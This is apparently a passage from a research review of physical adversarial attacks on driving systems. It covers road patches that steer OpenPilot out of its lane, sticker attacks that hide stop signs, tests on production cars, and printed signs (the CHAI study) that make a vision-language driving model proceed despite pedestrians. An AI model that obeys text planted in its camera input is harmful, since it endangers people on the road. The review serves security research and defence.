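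They tested 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California and tried to push the car left and right in each, which gave 80 scenarios. The attack counted as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. At the faintest of three settings, it succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average in those cases. At the two more visible settings, it succeeded every time, in just under 0.89 seconds.

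The researchers also tried drawing plain white lines in the same area, as a stronger version of Keen Lab's 2019 stickers. With a 12-metre area, the best line succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the dirty patch. At 36 metres, the lines succeeded in about half of the scenarios and the patch in all of them. Keen Lab's row of stickers had been shorter than 5 metres. The test used OpenPilot, not Tesla's network, but it suggests that Keen Lab's method depends on a gap in the real markings. That limits where an attacker could use it, though most towns have many junctions where such gaps occur.

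The evidence for the patch is incomplete because the 80 scenarios were digital. In a separate test, the researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's camera in front of them. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for, and a similar angle under 12 lighting conditions. In another test, a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials with the attack, and never touched them without it. However, the researchers did not put a patch on the road for these trials. They fed a recorded version of the attack's effect directly into the software, at the point where the lane network normally delivers its output.

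The Camry trials therefore could not show that a patch would fool the network from a moving car, but they did show that the car's other safety systems did very little once the network was wrong. The lane-departure warning, which relied on the same lane detection, stayed silent. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues acknowledged that they had not run the whole attack with a real car, because they had no private test track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph. They also could not try the patch on Tesla's system. The patch transferred between versions of OpenPilot with different lane networks 63% of the time on average.

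### Can the driver take over in time?

In its replies to Keen Lab in 2019 and to Jing and colleagues in 2021, Tesla relied on an attentive driver being able to correct the car. Both 2021 papers argued that the car moves too fast for the driver to do this, but they used quite different reaction times.

Sato and colleagues assumed a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, based on a Californian handbook for commercial drivers that allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. Jing and colleagues assumed 1.20 to 1.35 seconds, based on research on drivers who face unexpected events. Both figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues argued that theirs could be used for steering because a driver whose hands are idle while the car steers is in much the same position as one whose foot is off the brake.

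Jing and colleagues compared their figure with 0.918 seconds, the time in which they wrote that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways. That number is doubtful. At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres per second, or 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds, and the sideways movement is exactly half of this:

$$\frac{5.1\ \text{m}}{11.1\ \text{m/s}\times 0.918\ \text{s}}=0.50=\sin 30^\circ$$

The figure fits a car that is already angled 30 degrees across the road when timing starts. The paper does not describe timing the swerve, and such an exact ratio suggests that someone calculated the time from the speed and an assumed angle. A car that started out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move that far in 0.918 seconds, which exceeds both the acceleration of gravity and what ordinary tyres can normally provide.

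A more realistic estimate uses the limit of 3 m/s² on such systems' sideways acceleration that Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) cite in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. If the Tesla kept to this limit, moving 5.1 metres sideways took at least 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.2 to 1.35 seconds would have begun to correct the car before it had moved that far, but possibly after it had moved two metres or more, about its own width. The driver therefore has more time than Jing and colleagues claimed, but perhaps not enough to stay out of the oncoming lane.

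Other researchers measured drivers supervising automation, which neither paper had done. Paula and colleagues put 32 people in a simulator whose Level 2 system drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend, as the researchers had seen a Volkswagen and a Tesla do on real roads. The drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel, and all of them left their lane. In an earlier simulator study that the paper cites, a crosswind pushed the car off course, and drivers took an average of 1.27 seconds to respond with assistance on and 0.69 seconds when they were already steering.

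Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, reviewed similar work on failures that the automation doesn't alert the driver to, and gave following the wrong road marking as an example. Drivers in the laboratory responded in about one to two seconds when the need to steer was obvious. In the paper's own simulator experiment, drivers took longer when the car drifted more gently. People in such experiments know they must watch for trouble, so they probably respond faster than someone an hour into a commute.

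These measurements suggest that 2.5 seconds was too long for an attentive driver, which made Sato and colleagues' test easier to pass. Their result still holds, since 0.9 seconds is shorter than the fastest steering reaction that Paula and colleagues measured. However, Sato and colleagues stopped timing when the car touched the lane line, after it had moved only 0.285 metres sideways on a local road or 0.735 metres on a highway. A driver who reacts a few tenths of a second later has failed to keep the car in its lane but may still avoid a collision.

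A driver who noticed the marking could also act before the car swerved. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of still images of a road with the patch and asked whether they would take over. Fewer than a quarter said they would have done so before the attack began, even with the most visible pattern. The two fainter patterns worried people about as little as a clean patch did. Answers to an online survey are only a rough guide to behaviour at the wheel, but these suggest that most drivers would not take over because a road looked dirty.

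*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) found very few studies of remedies for such silent failures. In one, projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses. At Keen Lab's junction, such a display might have shown the path bending into the oncoming lane before the car began to turn.

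## From one model to the whole vehicle, 2022 to 2026

A car that misses a stop sign in one camera frame has often detected it in an earlier one, so driving software tracks objects over time. A typical tracker starts a track once the detector has found an object in a few consecutive frames and ends it only after the detector has missed the object in several. Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses four frames to start a track and six to end it. The planning software works from these tracks. A map or a second sensor may also contradict the camera, and limits on steering and braking keep a single bad frame from moving the car very far. From 2022, researchers began to measure how much effect an attack still has with these safeguards in place.

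### Hidden stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested the strongest published attacks for hiding a stop sign, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They printed five altered signs at full size and filmed them from the driving lane of a real road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often the targeted detector detected each sign at each distance, and reproduced those rates in a driving simulator by deleting detections at random. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and ordinary steering and speed controllers. It approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

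At the model level, the attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on average and the best reached 71.2%, but the car never ran the stop sign.

The 71.2% overstates the stickers' effect because it averages nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, an ordinary stop sign scores 66.4%, based on the rates in the paper. The stickers lowered detection only within the last 10 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph under hard braking. Another attack had the same problem at 30 mph, where the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so the car was already tracking it.

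The researchers then designed attacks with the car's movement in mind. Earlier designers had practised on all sign sizes equally often, but a sign looks small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. A sign of real size $L$ at distance $D$ has the size $s$ in the image, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens. At constant speed, the share of frames with each size follows from this:

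$$s=\frac{fL}{D},\qquad p(s)\propto\frac{1}{s^2}$$

They used sizes in this proportion, and only those that occur between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still stop. With this change, the car ran the sign in about 70% of trials on average. For one attack on the detector YOLO v5, model-level success rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, and the number of trials with a violation at 35 mph rose from zero to all ten.

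The original result of zero also depended on the simulated car's settings. With gentler braking, the unimproved YOLO v5 attack made the car run the sign 20% of the time with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Patterned T-shirts from earlier research, which hide a pedestrian, led to collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign. The older attacks could therefore affect some cars, but it was very hard to tell which ones from the attacks' model-level scores.

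### Lane scores and lane keeping

The usual benchmark for lane detection has a similar problem. It gives a point on a lane line far down the road the same weight as one just ahead of the car, though the near one matters more for steering. The benchmark compares a model's lane lines with lines people have marked on the image. A point counts as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true line, and a line counts as found if at least 85% of its points are correct. The F1 score combines the share of real lines the model finds with the share of its detected lines that are real.

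In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) instead measured how far a simulated car strayed from the centre of its lane within one second. They ran four public lane detection models on 100 short clips, with and without a version of the dirty road patch.

| Lane model | F1 score under attack | Drift under attack | Drift without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.31 | 0.48 m | 0.21 m |
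| UltraFast | 0.21 | 0.58 m | 0.18 m |
| LaneATT | 0.14 | 0.72 m | 0.21 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.13 | 0.38 m | 0.20 m |

PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score under attack, but the car drifted least when using it. The model fits a smooth curve to each lane line, and in the published examples these curves stayed roughly parallel to the real lines even when they were too far off to count as correct. SCNN classifies each pixel separately, as did the network in the Tesla that Keen Lab studied, and the patch made its detected lines bend sharply.

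The paper also argues that better benchmark scores may have made ordinary driving worse, because scores and drift had a strong negative correlation without an attack. That reading looks mistaken, since less drift is better and a negative correlation means that higher scores went with better driving. The correlation mostly disappeared under attack, which supports the narrower conclusion that a good score on clean roads, or even on attacked images, is not evidence that the car will stay in its lane during an attack.

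### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Until then, each test of these sign attacks on a commercial system had covered only one car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They chose the four from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested or which car produced which result.

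The researchers assumed a black-box attacker, who designs an attack on a public model and relies on it also working on the car's. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, again including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both. The six versions of the attacks and five recognition functions gave 30 combinations.

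The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver would have needed it, that is, before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

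In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The other two worked in all three drives, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. One of them used the design by Eykholt and colleagues. Neither attack hid the speed sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly measured model-level success, while the new figure counts drives in which a car's display failed to show the sign. Published transfer rates also did not show which attack was most likely to work on a production car. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, with a rate of 18.9%, worked on one.

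The low speed probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph, so the test gave the cars roughly six times as long to detect the sign. Three drives are also too few to show whether an attack always works or only usually does. The researchers explained that the light would have changed too much during longer sessions for a fair comparison. They estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales by five brands, and they had tested one model from each of four.

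### Cars that remember a sign

Part of the explanation may be what Wang and colleagues called spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops an object within three seconds. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until then.

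Such a memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise the real sign. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose that the car can detect a sign from distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise it. If the road ahead consists of $n$ equal stretches, and the attack works in a share $f_i$ of the frames in stretch $i$, the chances of success for the whole drive are

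$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The exponent is the number of opportunities to memorise a sign in each stretch. For example, with ten independent opportunities, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of working at all ten. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of working at least once. Real opportunities are not independent, because the same sticker in the same light tends to succeed or fail repeatedly. This makes the hiding attack stronger than in the example and the appearing attack weaker.

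When the researchers applied the formulas to white-box attacks, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for another team's hiding attack. That team's appearing attack reached 87.6%, although it had worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack.

Memory can't be the whole reason the production cars resisted the attacks. The one car without a memory displayed the stop sign under all six attacks, and the car that missed the sign under two of them had one. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones. Wang and colleagues presented memorization as only one potential major factor.

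That study did not cover lanes, so any lesson for Keen Lab's stickers is an inference. The pattern does fit, since the lab found it hard to hide a real lane line and easy to make a false one appear. But lane software has to keep revising its lines as the road bends, and it may not store them the way these cars store signs. The false lane may instead have lasted because the stickers only had to work for part of the way, as the car was already following the real centre line by the middle of the junction. According to EV Design & Manufacturing, Israeli researchers also made a Tesla on Autopilot veer into the oncoming lane by projecting fake lane markers onto an empty car park.

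### Pictures that cars read as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested appearing attacks on two production cars. The researchers used an image generator to create pictures resembling street art or logos, and adjusted them until YOLO v5 recognised a traffic sign. They printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and drove each car past them ten times per set-up, with the poster straight ahead or off to the side. After every drive they moved the car away so that its memory of that drive would not affect the next result. One car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h and the other a warning about children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of drives.

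They also asked people what they saw, which McAfee's researchers had not reported doing with their tape. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so most people did not make the cars' mistake. The pictures were less successful as camouflage, since only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

The production-car result concerns what the cars displayed. The group used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a car brake, and the car stopped in all ten runs. Older appearing attacks never made it stop because the detector recognised them only at short range. A single brief detection may therefore put a false sign on the dashboard but come too late to make the car brake.

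### Written instructions to a driving system

Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to decide what a vehicle should do. Kong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that older physical attacks transfer poorly to such systems because those attacks target object detection. The new systems' ability to follow written instructions is also a weakness that a lane detector lacks.

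In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs in plain language to attack AI models that guide vehicles. The attack is black-box, and the attacker can query the model beforehand. A program searches for wording that works across many images of a scene, then adjusts the colour, font, size and position of the text. In one example, the driving system DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but the same word in slightly different colours made it decide to go. The signs produced the attacker's chosen decision in 81.8% of the DriveLM tests and in at least 87% of trials with a real robotic vehicle. The Drive described that vehicle as a miniature car, so the trials were quite different from tests of a production car in traffic.

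The attack can work even when the model detects the hazard, so better detection would not prevent it. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the model recognised an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded from the words "PROCEED ONWARD" that continuing was safe. The researchers suggest filtering the text in an image before the system acts on it, training models not to obey arbitrary text, and authenticating instructions. Authentication would be difficult on a road because genuine stop signs are also unauthenticated written instructions.

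*Beyond Crash* (2026) gives the attacker a different goal, which is to lead the victim's car to a destination of the attacker's choice. A vehicle drives in front of the car and displays patterns that steer it there turn by turn. The researchers demonstrated this in a simulator and on a small model car. The attack partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' question about motive, because knocking down a stop sign may cause a crash but cannot lead a car to a chosen place.

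### Lessons for safety-critical systems

The most common recommendation in this research is to test the whole system. *AD²* (2026), which examines interference with a car's camera signal, notes that attack studies still rarely use closed-loop tests, in which the car's movement determines what its camera records next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for such tests on real hardware. These are difficult to run when the expected result is a crash, so *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) uses a simulator. *MetAdv* (2025) links a simulator to physical vehicles as a compromise. After the McAfee test, Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test". Later results suggest that such a test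 should also cover how the car responds to what it detects.

Test results also depend on how much testers assume the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues want more work on black-box attacks, which require no knowledge of a system's internals, because manufacturers keep their systems closed. This is a sensible default, but Keen Lab learned a good deal about one Tesla by breaking into it, and a manufacturer that tests only against black-box attacks would miss attackers who do the same.

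The car's memory of signs strengthens Keen Lab's case for checking perception against other information. As Wang and colleagues point out, a defence against hiding attacks needs to restore the sign only once, because the car will then remember it, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work every time. A plausibility check would therefore have to reject a false sign before the car stored it. *AD²* suggests handing control to a simpler backup controller when the system detects an attack, though its researchers have not yet built one.

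There is a case for focusing on ordinary failures instead of attacks. Experts told FreightWaves in 2019 that Keen Lab's road attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles, and ordinary failures are much easier to find than attackers. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reported a Belgian road-safety group's tests of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's current driver-assistance software. It displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones tested, although nobody had tampered with the signs. It drove through at 50 km/h despite having correctly identified a 30 km/h sign moments earlier. This is the reverse of the stop-sign simulations, because the camera system was right and the car still did the wrong thing. The supervising driver also had to abort several attempts to overtake cyclists. An attentive driver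 thus remains part of Tesla's safety case, as in its reply to Keen Lab.

If money for safety is limited, it should go towards fixing a fault that appears in nine zones out of ten before defending against a poster attack that nobody has yet carried out. Research on ordinary faults and research on attacks overlap, though. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 94 simulated road scenes with shadows, tyre marks, repairs and reflections. Sunlight through a roadside rail, for example, can throw bright stripes on the road that look like lane markings. These effects lowered the F1 scores of common lane models by 10.7% on average and led OpenPilot and Apollo into simulated accidents. The researchers chose scenes likely to mislead, so the figures do not show how often this happens on real roads.

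Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, connect adversarial examples with safety of the intended functionality, an existing branch of safety engineering that deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. Under that approach, an engineer would have to deal with the false lane line whether a person or sunlight created it. It is less clear that one remedy would work for both. Zhang and colleagues' training method improved results by 3.76% under difficult lighting, but they excluded deliberate lane attacks from their study.
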